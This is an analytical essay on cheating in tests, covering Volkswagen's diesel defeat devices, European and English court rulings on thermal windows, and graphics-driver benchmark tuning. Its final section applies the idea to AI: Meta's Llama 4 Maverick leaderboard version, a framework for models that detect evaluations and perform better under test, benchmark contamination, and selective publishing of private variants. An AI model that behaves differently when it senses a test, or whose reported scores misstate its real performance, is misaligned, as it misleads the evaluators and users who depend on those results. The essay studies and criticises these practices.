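American courts sentenced Liang and Schmidt within about two years of the EPA's notice. By November 2025, according to inSüdthüringen's *VW-Abgasskandal*, former Volkswagen managers had long since served their American prison terms.

The main German trial, in Braunschweig, lasted almost four years, and the court heard about 150 witnesses over 174 days. According to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal*, engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, while their superiors insisted that nobody had raised the question of illegality. In May 2025, the court convicted all four defendants of fraud and put the damage at about €2.1 billion. It sentenced a former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. A former board member for development,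 who ranked above both, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months.

All four regard themselves as scapegoats. Their appeals were still open in late 2026, so their convictions were not final. Stadler's conviction is final, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

Winterkorn's case has not reached a verdict. The court separated it from the others in September 2021 because of his health. His trial began in 2024 but stopped after a few days, and the court later suspended the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial. He denies criminal responsibility, and it is unclear whether the trial will resume. Four other trials were running in Braunschweig in late 2026. The newest has six defendants and hearings scheduled until December 2028, more than 13 years after the EPA's notice.

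### Why American owners got more

American owners of 2.0-litre cars could sell them back to Volkswagen at their value before the scandal, or keep them and have them repaired once regulators had approved a repair. Either way, they also received a cash payment. About $10 billion of the $14.7 billion was for owners, which works out at up to $21,000 per car. Another $2.7 billion went to reducing NOx pollution elsewhere, and Volkswagen had to invest $2.0 billion over ten years in infrastructure and publicity for zero-emission vehicles.

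Most European owners initially got only a recall and new software. In Germany, about 250,000 customers received compensation through a settlement in 2020, typically between €1,350 and €6,250 each. In May of that year, Germany's highest civil court decided that buyers who sued could return their cars for the purchase price, less a deduction for the distance driven. In England, a court did not rule on similar claims against other carmakers until 2026.

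The definition of a defeat device explains little of this difference, because the basic American and European definitions are much the same (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016).

The emission limits mattered more. The European limit for most of the affected cars was 0.18 grams of NOx per kilometre, about four times the American one. A software update could plausibly bring a car under the European limit, whereas many American cars needed new parts or could not be fully repaired. In January 2016, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*), which left the company with few alternatives to buying them back.

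The legal systems also differed. An American class action covers every affected owner who does not opt out, so Volkswagen faced nearly half a million claims at once. German owners had to sue or register a claim themselves. In Europe, national authorities approved cars for the whole EU, and no European agency had the EPA's power to take a manufacturer to court for penalties. Volkswagen's confession didn't help European owners much, because the company had insisted on a clause limiting the Statement of Facts to US law and continued to dispute that the software was illegal in Europe.

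### Tests that are harder to recognise

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to tell all manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its testing. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reprinted the announcement. The agency could now test a car in any conditions a driver might reasonably encounter, and it declined to tell manufacturers in advance what the extra tests would be. The standard cycles stayed public, so manufacturers could still design for them and outsiders could repeat them.

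Unannounced changes to a test can expose cheating by cars, as they did with the graphics drivers, but a car's emissions also change for legitimate reasons, so testers have to vary one condition at a time and look for sudden jumps. ICCT's *A step-by-step methodology for vehicle testing to catch defeat devices* describes such a procedure, which its researchers tried on two Mercedes diesels. In the official laboratory test, NOx emissions were 0.85 times the limit. In a more demanding city cycle, they were 9.9 times the limit at 23°C, 16 times at 12°C and 20 times at 0°C. The researchers inferred that the software probably reduced exhaust recirculation and urea treatment below about 12°C and under some other conditions. Mercedes denied wrongdoing.

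The EU went further and moved part of the test onto the road. A European Commission working group had already compared road tests with randomly generated laboratory cycles before the scandal, so the change was not simply a response to Volkswagen. The group's members also supplied much of the data for a study of 15 diesel cars by ICCT (2014). Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. On the road, they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which was later reduced to about 1.5 times.

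Traffic, hills and weather make every road test different, so software cannot compare the trip with a stored curve as Volkswagen's did. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style of a test, and a manufacturer could weaken the emission controls outside those limits. When the older Mercedes cars were driven on trips that met the European conditions, NOx was 4.7 and 6.4 times the limit, enough to fail even the initial allowance. On a colder trip outside those conditions, it was 8.3 times the limit, which the official road test would have missed.

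In 2019, the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less NOx in its tests than the previous generation. The road test probably caused much of this reduction, because the laboratory limit for these cars had not changed. But the road test applied only to new cars, and millions of older diesels stayed on the road.

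## Where permitted adjustment ends and cheating begins

Volkswagen admitted that its software existed to beat a test, so judging it doesn't require a careful definition of cheating. Other cases are harder to judge. ATI, Intel and Samsung each defended what they had done as a normal adjustment, and several carmakers are still making similar arguments in court.

### The argument against test-specific behaviour

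The usual objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test stands for a class of uses, and people read the score to predict how the product will perform in all of them.
2. The change takes effect only in the test.
3. The score therefore no longer predicts performance in use.

John Carmack objected in November 2001, after ATI's driver turned out to recognise his game Quake III. In a statement that a reader copied into Slashdot's *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications*, he wrote that any automatic optimisation based on a benchmark's name is wrong. He argued that a benchmark should show how similar programs will run, but this kind of change helps only the one program reviewers happened to choose.

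Carmack accepted drivers that recognise a program to work around bugs or to remember the user's settings for a particular game. He also accepted that driver programmers have to make trade-offs, for example by letting a rarely used feature run slowly so that a common one runs fast. Where more speed would reduce picture quality, he wanted the user to choose, starting from a default that follows the rules of the graphics interface exactly.

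Carmack ruled out automatic departures from those rules, even when the driver's programmers were sure the departures would make no difference, because the next version of a game might depend on a rule that the driver ignores. He said this had already happened with Quake III and games derived from it.

The Register challenged both premises in its defence of ATI, arguing that nobody should judge a card by a single program and that players should stop treating Quake III as the ultimate benchmark. This is sound advice, but it doesn't make the first premise false. Reviewers can't test every game, including those that don't exist yet, so buyers will keep using a few scores to predict how a card will perform in other games.

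The Register's point about the second premise was better. ATI's change took effect whenever anyone played Quake III, and buyers got the same driver as reviewers. The Register wrote that it would have sided with ATI's critics if the company had sent reviewers far better drivers than it released to the public.

Whether this defence works depends on what the score is meant to predict. ATI's score accurately predicted how fast Quake III would run at home, though it didn't reflect the loss of picture quality. It overstated how fast other games would run. The defence fails completely for 3DMark03, because it is a benchmark that nobody plays as a game.

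Samsung also disputed the second premise, saying that the Galaxy S4's camera, browser and other apps could use the same graphics frequency as the benchmarks. If that had been true in practice, a benchmark would have been one demanding app among several. The defence was reasonable in principle, but AnandTech's measurements contradicted it.

Test-specific behaviour makes a score less reliable, but someone has to measure the gap between performance in the test and in normal use to know by how much. A score that is 3% too high still predicts performance fairly well, and if all competing products inflate their scores equally, their ranking stays correct.

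Tuning a driver for a game that people actually play is still useful, because regular players of that game benefit even if other games gain nothing. But it has less visible drawbacks. Carmack warned that convoluted special-case code causes trouble for as long as it exists, and that when a game update conflicts with such a driver, players send angry letters to the game's developer.

### The same picture and the same work

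Futuremark needed a rule it could check without knowing what a driver's programmers had intended. In May 2003 it accepted optimisation in games because, it said, "the rendered image is exactly what the developer intended". The Register later quoted this statement alongside the company's retraction. Futuremark also wanted every card to do the same work in its benchmark, because otherwise the scores would compare different tasks.

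These criteria sort the known cases quite differently:

| Case | Same picture? | Same work? |
|---|---|---|
| ATI and Quake III, 2001 | No | No |
| Nvidia's clipping planes, 2003 | Yes, along the benchmark's own camera path | No |
| ATI's reordered shaders, 2003 | Yes, according to ATI | Arguably yes |
| Intel and 3DMark Vantage, 2009 | Yes | Disputed |
| Samsung Galaxy S4, 2013 | Yes | Yes |

All five break Carmack's rule but satisfy The Register's condition that buyers get what reviewers get. The Galaxy S4 meets both of Futuremark's criteria, although its score overstated how fast games would run. Futuremark designed the criteria to catch drivers that skip work, so they don't catch a phone that does all the work but at a speed unavailable to games. This may be why Futuremark's 2013 rule for phones instead required them to run the benchmark like any other application.

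The softened statement of June 2003 rested on another idea, that each chip has its own best way of running a program. The Register thought that a benchmark with separate code for each manufacturer could give more realistic results, because game developers can write such code too. But it also noted that Futuremark would have to update the benchmark whenever a manufacturer found a new optimisation, and that a manufacturer whose improvements missed the deadline would complain of bias.

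This amounts to claiming that a tuned benchmark predicts performance in games better than an untuned one. That could be true if developers usually tune their games for Nvidia's chips and the benchmark's tuning resembles what an ordinary game would get. But Nvidia's engineers could study a single published program with a fixed camera path, and they would give few games as much attention.

### The American definition and the Cadillacs

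Car emissions regulators faced this problem about 30 years before the makers of graphics benchmarks did. The EPA prohibited "defeat devices" in a December 1972 advisory circular. The following year it told manufacturers to stop using switches that weakened emission controls in cold weather. Volkswagen later paid $120,000 to settle a complaint that it had not disclosed such switches. These early defeat devices responded to temperature and did not need to detect a test.

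The current US rule, in section 86.1803-01 of the federal regulations, works in two stages. It first defines an auxiliary emission control device as any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to turn on, adjust, delay or turn off part of the emission controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

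- The official test already includes substantially the same conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, and keeps them from losing speed or power when the emission controls are in an abnormal state.

A device can meet this definition even if it doesn't detect tests and its maker didn't intend to cheat. Manufacturers have to list their auxiliary devices when they apply for a certificate and justify any that weaken the emission controls, so the EPA can consider the exceptions before a car goes on sale.

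The Cadillacs of 1991 to 1995 fit the definition because driving with the air conditioning on is normal use. A richer fuel mixture kept their engines from stalling when it was on, but also raised carbon monoxide emissions to about three times the limit. In November 1995, the US government announced a settlement with General Motors worth about $45 million, covering about 470,000 cars. It included an $11 million fine, and the rest paid for the recall and for projects to reduce pollution.

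General Motors disagreed with the government's interpretation of the rules. It could have invoked the second exception, because an engine that stalls in traffic may well cause an accident, but it settled, so no court decided whether the exception applied. The EPA also added a test procedure with the air conditioning on, which it phased in from the 2000 model year.

### The European definition

The EU's definition, a single sentence in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, uses much of the American wording. Under it, a defeat device is an element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to activate or alter the operation of any part of the emission control system, and that reduces the system's effectiveness in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the English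 judgment on about 1.6 million diesel claims, divided this definition into six parts.

Article 5(2) contains three exceptions, which correspond to the first three American ones. Its exception for damage is worded more narrowly than the American one, because it refers to protecting the engine rather than the vehicle and adds "and for safe operation of the vehicle".

The dispute is about the words "for the purpose of". Read literally, they cover any device meant to alter the emission controls, which includes almost any temperature-dependent setting. Several carmakers have argued that they cover only devices meant to cheat in the test. The reading determines whether a thermal window, a setting that reduces emission control when the air is outside a certain temperature range, counts as a defeat device.

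### Thermal windows at the EU's highest court

A typical thermal window reduces exhaust gas recirculation in the cold. The official European test took place at 20 to 30°C, so a car could recirculate plenty of exhaust in the laboratory and much less on a winter morning. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which used its curves to detect a test, this software responds to the temperature in the same way wherever the car is.

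Manufacturers had engineering reasons for doing this. Recirculated exhaust carries soot, which can clog the valve and cooler, and combustion becomes less stable when cold air enters the engine. Renault told the English court about what it called its "Incidentology Crisis". Between August 2003 and August 2007, it recorded an average of about 6,000 incidents a month with the recirculation systems in its earlier diesels. In 2007, one of these cars caught fire while a journalist was using it to follow the Tour de France.

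The claimants had a good reply to the manufacturers' claim that recirculation in the cold was harmful. All the lead manufacturers later issued software updates that used high rates of recirculation over a much wider range of conditions, but they did not change the factors they had declared to the authorities for wear and for how often the particulate filter needs cleaning. If recirculation in the cold were as harmful as they said, one would expect those factors to get worse.

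The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in the French case *CLCV*. The judgment does not name the manufacturer, but the facts match Volkswagen's original software. An expert had found that if the recirculation valve had worked in traffic as it did in the test, the cars would have emitted about 50% less NOx and about 5% more carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide. The court held that a device that detects the test in order to improve emission control is a defeat device, even if the improvement also occasionally happens in ordinary driving. It read the exceptions strictly, holding that clogging and ageing do not justify a defeat device because they are foreseeable, and that only an immediate risk of damage that makes driving dangerous can.

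Volkswagen had meanwhile removed the test recognition from these engines and introduced a thermal window. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the court ruled that a version that fully controlled emissions only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres was also a defeat device. Protecting the engine could not justify the device if it operated for most of the year in normal driving, or if another technical solution had been available when the authorities approved the car.

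Another ruling concerned a milder version of the temperature window, in which recirculation fell to 85% between −9 and 11°C and stopped below −9°C. The court held that even the 15% reduction was enough to count as a defeat device, and that a manufacturer could not justify it by the cost of better technology. In 2023, in a case against Mercedes, it ruled that buyers must be able to claim compensation even if the manufacturer was only negligent. In 2025 it extended this right to defeat devices installed through a software update.

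The EU court therefore looks mainly at how a device affects emissions in normal use. In January 2024, a German administrative court applying these rulings held explicitly that "for the purpose of" is not a subjective test.

### The English judgment of July 2026

The English claimants owned diesel cars built roughly between 2012 and 2018. To keep the litigation manageable, the High Court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged that these cars contained about 40 defeat devices, but said only about seven detected the test. Nobody alleged that any of the devices was a copy of Volkswagen's.

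Cockerill described the two sides' positions as extremes. Under the claimants' reading, software that momentarily cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would be a prohibited defeat device, and nearly every car of that generation would contain one. Some manufacturers' reading would have allowed them almost anything, as long as the car passed the test.

On 10 July 2026, the judge adopted a narrow definition. A defeat device must sense one or more test conditions, including the test's boundary, and "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it senses a test. Devices that merely work less well outside the test do not count. The ruling on the law binds the parties in all 13 groups of claims, including those whose cars the court did not examine (Mondaq, 2026).

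Both sides accepted that the NOx limits applied only in the official test, so the Regulation did not require a car to meet them on the road. This supports her reading, because banning every device that made emission controls less effective outside the test would come close to imposing that requirement. Her definition fits the Regulation's wording less well. The Regulation refers to normal use and to reduced effectiveness, but her definition needs neither phrase, and she wrote that under it there was no need to decide what they meant.

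English courts were not bound by EU rulings made after 2020, though they could take them into account. *CLCV* came a few days before the deadline and therefore still bound the court, but Cockerill thought it was compatible with her definition because the device in that case did recognise the test. She declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, for several reasons:

- The Austrian court that referred the case had wrongly told the EU court that diesel cars had to pass an emissions test at −7°C. That test did not apply to diesels, and for petrol cars its limits were 15 to 18 times higher than the normal ones.
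- The parties in *GSMB Invest* had agreed that temperatures below 15°C and altitudes above 1,000 metres were normal. In England the parties disputed this and called experts on it.
- The EU court had assumed in effect that the emission limits applied outside the test.
- It had considered one engine from one manufacturer on limited evidence, whereas the English court heard weeks of evidence about many.

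The first two points are good reasons to doubt the EU court's conclusion about which temperatures are normal, but they do not show that a defeat device must be intended to behave differently in a test. Even by Cockerill's fallback definition, normal conditions include temperatures from 3 to 30°C, so a temperature window that cut emission control below 15°C would still cut it in some normal driving.

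### The two devices that the court condemned

The judgment lists one of Mercedes's devices, the coolant temperature setpoint, as a device that recognises the test. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling on the timetable for damages, confirms that this device made Mercedes liable for the cars that contained it. Press accounts nonetheless disagree about Mercedes, and Just Auto reported that the court upheld none of the allegations against the company.

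The Mercedes device affected how the car regulated its engine coolant temperature. It operated when the air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure matched the conditions of the official test, and it ran on a timer. If the engine started within the test's permitted temperatures, the timer lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes' engineering expert had no credible explanation for this, and the company removed the device in a December 2015 update.

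The confusion in the press probably arose because NOx hardly changed when testers disabled the device and reran the official cycle. The allegation against Mercedes would therefore have failed under a definition that requires reduced effectiveness. It succeeded under Cockerill's definition because the device sensed the test and the judge inferred its purpose from the way it worked.

The other device was in some older Peugeot-Citroën diesels. It split the main injection of fuel into two parts when seven main conditions were met, which all coincided with the most demanding part of the test's motorway section. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But she found that it detected the test, because it hardly ever operated on the road. It ran for only one second across the road tests of all the cars that had it.

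This finding makes the purpose requirement less demanding than its wording suggests. The High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), describes it as a need for "an intention", but the judge inferred the purpose from the conditions in which each device operated, so claimants don't have to find out what the engineers were thinking. A maker can't escape liability just by showing that a device had some other benefit if drivers almost never receive that benefit on the road.

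### What a broader definition would have changed

Cockerill also decided what she would have found if her narrow definition of a defeat device was wrong. On her view of normal driving conditions, by Constable's count, the claimants would have proved one of ten alleged devices at Mercedes, three of six at Peugeot-Citroën, four of eight at Renault and four of eight at Nissan, or 12 of 32 in total. The claimants calculated that 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have contained at least one defeat device, compared with three under the narrow definition.

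Constable's count does not include Ford, but the High Court's press summary states that a different definition would have produced findings against every lead manufacturer. Cockerill's list partly explains the discrepancy. One Ford device, which controlled the NOx storage catalyst, would count if the court also accepted the claimants' much wider view of normal driving, from −15 to 40°C.

Many of the allegations failed for lack of proof. The claimants had to show that a particular setting made the emission controls less effective, and the judge thought that analysing the software alone would rarely be enough. Road tests were hard to interpret because the cars were old and the results varied. Even on the same dynamometer, repeated tests could differ by 10% either way. A broad definition therefore doesn't help claimants much unless they can isolate the effect of one setting among many.

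### Appeals and damages

The claimants' lawyers argue that Cockerill's definition is too narrow and conflicts with the EU court's rulings (Solicitors Journal, *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling*, 2026). The High Court refused them permission to appeal on 8 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Leigh Day, one of the law firms, announced that it would ask the Court of Appeal directly (*Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). After the July judgment, Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were also considering appealing the findings they had lost (Clifford Chance, *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, 2026).

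The July judgment gave owners a right to sue over a defeat device but did not decide what they had lost. Constable allowed the damages trial to go ahead only against Mercedes, with three sample claimants. The claimants say their cars were worth less than they paid and also want at least £500 each for distress. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports the company's reply that drivers suffered no loss. Coverage from late 2026 does not yet mention an award of damages or a decision by the Court of Appeal.

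### Hard cases

Three questions help to separate permitted adjustment from cheating in difficult cases: whether the product detects the test, whether it behaves differently in the test than in ordinary use, and whether the maker intended or concealed that difference.

The Cadillacs could detect only that no test was under way, but the gap between test and road emissions was large. General Motors had a reason for the richer mixture unrelated to testing, so the case looks as much like careless engineering as cheating. This did not matter under the American definition, but the company might have been cleared under the English one, because the cleaner setting also ran whenever an owner drove with the air conditioning off, unlike the split injection, which almost never ran on the road.

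A thermal window can produce a large gap between test and road emissions in winter without recognising a test. Whether a maker concealed it depends on what the maker told the approval authority. An EU regulation of 2008 already required manufacturers to explain how exhaust gas recirculation worked, including at low temperatures, so a maker that didn't mention cutting recirculation in cold weather left out information the authority was entitled to. In May 2016 the duty widened to cover every strategy that modified the normal emission controls and the conditions in which it operated. From July 2017, manufacturers also had to declare that a car contained no prohibited defeat device.

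Fiat's timer ran on every trip, but its limit was slightly longer than a test, and its labels suggest an intention to treat tests and ordinary trips differently. Cockerill described an unnamed manufacturer's timer as a cruder relative of Volkswagen's device. It reduced recirculation after 22 minutes, when the European test lasted 20. Fiat's timer would probably count under her definition too, since it sensed the boundary of the test.

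Intel's driver had a list of programs to recognise, which included both the 3DMark Vantage benchmark and several real games, so it helps to judge each entry separately. The listed games' scores matched what players experienced, but the 3DMark Vantage score did not match performance in games left off the list. Although Intel openly defended the method when reviewers asked about it, the benchmark's entry was deliberate, and people who saw only the published score had no way to know about it. Removing 3DMark Vantage from the list would have resolved the objection without reducing the benefit to players.

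The table applies the three legal definitions to the car cases. "Probably" marks entries that follow from a definition's wording but that no court has ruled on.

| Device | US definition | EU court's reading | English High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's test-cycle curves | Yes; Volkswagen admitted it | Yes | Yes |
| Cadillac's air-conditioning trigger | Yes, according to the US government; settled | Probably | Probably not |
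| Thermal window that cuts control below 15°C | Probably, unless an exception applies | Yes | Probably not, unless it serves to detect the test |
| Fiat's timer | Probably, unless an exception applies | Probably | Probably |
| Mercedes' coolant device | Probably not, without proof of reduced effectiveness | Unclear | Yes |

English law now prohibits the coolant device, which made no measurable difference to NOx in the official test, but permits the thermal window, which lets cars pollute more on cold days. This is consistent if the offence is deceiving the test, but makes little sense if the law is meant to make the air cleaner, as the EU court understands it.

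## AI models submitted for testing that differ from the released ones

Every car in the diesel cases had the same software on the dynamometer as on the road. But in April 2025, Meta advertised a language model with a score from a different model.

### Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download its weights. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick as good value for its performance and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version".

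LMArena's visitors vote between pairs of unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties. Meta's score of 1417 put it second.

Users noticed that the model on LMArena didn't behave like the one they had downloaded. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people found the LMArena model's behaviour drastically different from Maverick's on other services, even when those services used Meta's recommended system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question). The models differed because the one on LMArena was, in the words of Meta's own announcement, an "experimental chat version".

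Within days, LMArena responded in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to revise its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes.

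According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were consistently long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard. The released Maverick was not yet on LMArena, so the comparisons did not include its answers to the same prompts.

LMArena then added the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News. The ranking alone doesn't show how much less voters liked it than the experimental version.

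Meta didn't deny that the versions differed. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the experimental one was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's name included "Experimental". But Heise found no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. A careful reader of the announcement could tell that another version had earned the score, but not how it differed or how well the released one would do.

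In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If he is right, Meta also chose special versions for tests other than LMArena. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was generally critical of Meta's AI work, and in the quoted remarks he doesn't name the other benchmarks or say how large any gap was.

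### Ferrara's three conditions

Ferrara defines an AI defeat device by what a model does, without reference to anyone's intentions. The definition takes a model, M, a test, and the test's stated criterion for a good result, φ. The model contains a defeat device if some measurable property of its input, π, meets three conditions:

- **Discriminator:** the property is more common in the test than in ordinary use, or less common. In symbols, P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
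- **Concealed swap:** the model's output differs systematically depending on whether the property is present, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operator has declared that the property triggers a change.
- **Gap:** the average result on the stated criterion is better in the test than in ordinary use by some positive margin, E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

Suppose every question in a benchmark begins with the heading "Exam question", but only 1% of ordinary questions do. Suppose also that a model answers 90% of questions correctly when they have the heading and 70% of equally hard questions when they don't. It scores 90% on the benchmark and 70.2% in ordinary use (0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 70), a gap of 19.8 percentage points. If the developer has not told anyone about the heading's effect, the model meets all three conditions.

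Ferrara's definition of a defeat device requires concealment, unlike the American, European and English definitions for cars. This requirement excludes openly declared behaviour, such as a model refusing a request and explaining that the request looks like a test of its safeguards. The definition does not require intent, so it covers devices that a developer built as well as any that arise unintentionally from training.

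Ferrara also separates a test's stated criterion from its intended purpose. On LMArena, the criterion is how often people prefer a model's answers, and the purpose is to find out which models serve people best. A version tuned to please voters can do very well on the criterion, but its score may give people little information about the model they can use.

Ferrara considers Maverick the clearest documented case of a "metadata" trigger, a signal outside the text of the prompt. The signal here was that LMArena's queries went to the experimental version. Ferrara classifies the swap as one that raises quality, and the device as engineered because people at Meta set it up.

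### Whether "defeat device" fits Maverick

The published accounts contain no evidence that the experimental model detected when it was running on LMArena. As far as anyone has reported, it would have given the same long, cheerful answers anywhere.

Ferrara's definition describes a single model whose output depends on its input, but Meta supplied two models. The definition fits poorly even if M stands for everything Meta offered under the name Maverick and π for whether a question came from LMArena. Anyone who downloaded Maverick could run it on their own computer without sending Meta their questions, so Meta could not route those questions to one version or the other.

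It is also doubtful that the case meets the concealment condition. Meta briefly declared that an experimental version earned the score, and on a strict reading that is enough to fail the condition. On a more generous reading, this did not count as a declaration because it left out what readers needed to know, that the downloadable model was different and had no LMArena score of its own.

The gap between the two versions is the best-supported part of the classification because LMArena ranked both by the same method, whereas laboratory and road tests of a car always differ somewhat in their conditions.

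If a manufacturer measures a thousand graphics cards and sends the fastest one to a reviewer, the review overstates what most buyers will get, even though the card doesn't recognise a benchmark or change its behaviour. Most people would call this a misleading sample rather than a defeat device. Maverick went further, because a lucky buyer might get a card as fast as the reviewer's, but nobody could download the experimental model. It was more like a review unit built specially for the reviewer. The Register had that kind of practice in mind when it wrote that it would have condemned ATI for sending reviewers far better drivers than the public got.

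Ferrara's broader use of the term has some merit. Someone who chooses a model by its score makes the same mistake whether software or an employee swapped the models. If the term covered only software, a developer could avoid the label by swapping models before submission.

"Defeat device" describes the effect of Meta's choice better than its mechanism. "Test variant", meaning a version that is evaluated but not released, is more accurate. The mechanism matters because it determines where an investigator should look. Rewording the prompts on LMArena, the equivalent of renaming Quake III, would probably not have exposed the experimental version, because it had no test-specific behaviour to disable. People found the difference by comparing it with the model they had downloaded.

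### Contamination

Contamination also inflates scores. It occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, and Ferrara counts it as a defeat device. The discriminator is implicit, because the model has memorised some of the questions, and the swap is the better answer it gives to them. Ferrara calls the origin "engineered (incidental)", which allows for developers who included the benchmark by accident.

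In contamination, unlike in the Maverick case, the tested model and the released model are the same. A user who asks a memorised question gets the same good answer as the tester. The score is misleading because it is taken to measure performance on a whole class of questions, most of which the model has never seen. The condition of concealment is also hard to apply, because a developer who doesn't know that the training data contains the benchmark cannot disclose it.

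The definition does not clearly separate contamination from an ordinary weakness. Ferrara excludes a model that only performs worse on unfamiliar inputs, arguing that no property of the input triggers the change. But resemblance to the training data is a property of the input. The same model can be described as better on familiar questions or worse on unfamiliar ones, so the exclusion needs another justification. One possible justification is that a benchmark's readers assume its questions are new to the model.

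Developers can also train on questions that resemble a test without copying any of them. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data but kept the total amount of training the same. When they raised the share of LMArena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve results on other tasks.

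LMArena, now called Arena, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard. This makes some gain on the leaderboard plausible, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way would gain as much there as on ArenaHard.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

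A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues looked for private variants in a sample of LMArena comparisons from January to March 2025. Most of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on LMArena. They found none from academic laboratories, ten from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's in March, just before the release of Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

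Choosing the best result inflates the score: even if every variant has the same expected score, the highest of their actual scores will on average exceed it. This is because a model's score depends partly on its ability and partly on which people happened to vote and what they asked, so the model with the highest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

How far the best variant's score exceeds the average depends on the spread of the scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 27 about 2.0. Each additional variant therefore helps less, but testing even a few is worthwhile when the spread is wide.

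Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the gain in their simulations. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary of the findings gives about 100 points for ten. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. In its reply, Arena disputes a claim of more than 100 points, so Singh and colleagues may have corrected the main text to the lower figure without updating the summary.

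Arena argued that the simulated gain reflected a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, and that new votes after the release would gradually remove this gain. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons.

Cohere's researchers got some idea of the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard without telling LMArena, along with two different versions of a larger model.

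| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Difference | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 38 | 9 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point difference, as Arena pointed out. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance, in this case by four places. The 38-point difference could be partly real. Ranks can also be misleading, since a modest difference in points was enough to move a model nine places in this experiment.

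The disagreement is partly about which kind of gain matters. Arena's figure seems to measure the gain from luck, which disappears as votes accumulate. The gain from a real difference between variants would remain, and Arena thinks it is good if the leaderboard helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable when the developer releases the winner and people use it for the sort of conversation LMArena measures, but testing several variants is still unfair to a rival that submits only once. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a stronger family because its developer could choose among several variants.

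Willison thought LMArena's first response missed this point. LMArena had stressed that it published a score only for the version a developer released, but the developer could still use the scores to choose that version and leave the other scores unpublished. Willison added that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

Testing many models and choosing the best is not a defeat device under Ferrara's conditions if the developer releases that model. Nothing detects that a test is under way, and users get the same model that the voters judged. The score overstates the model's performance only by the part that came from luck.

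Maverick was different because the version with the published score was not the one Meta released. Arena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental version's second place. With 27 private variants, Meta may have chosen the experimental version from a large group, but Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 1417 score came from selection.

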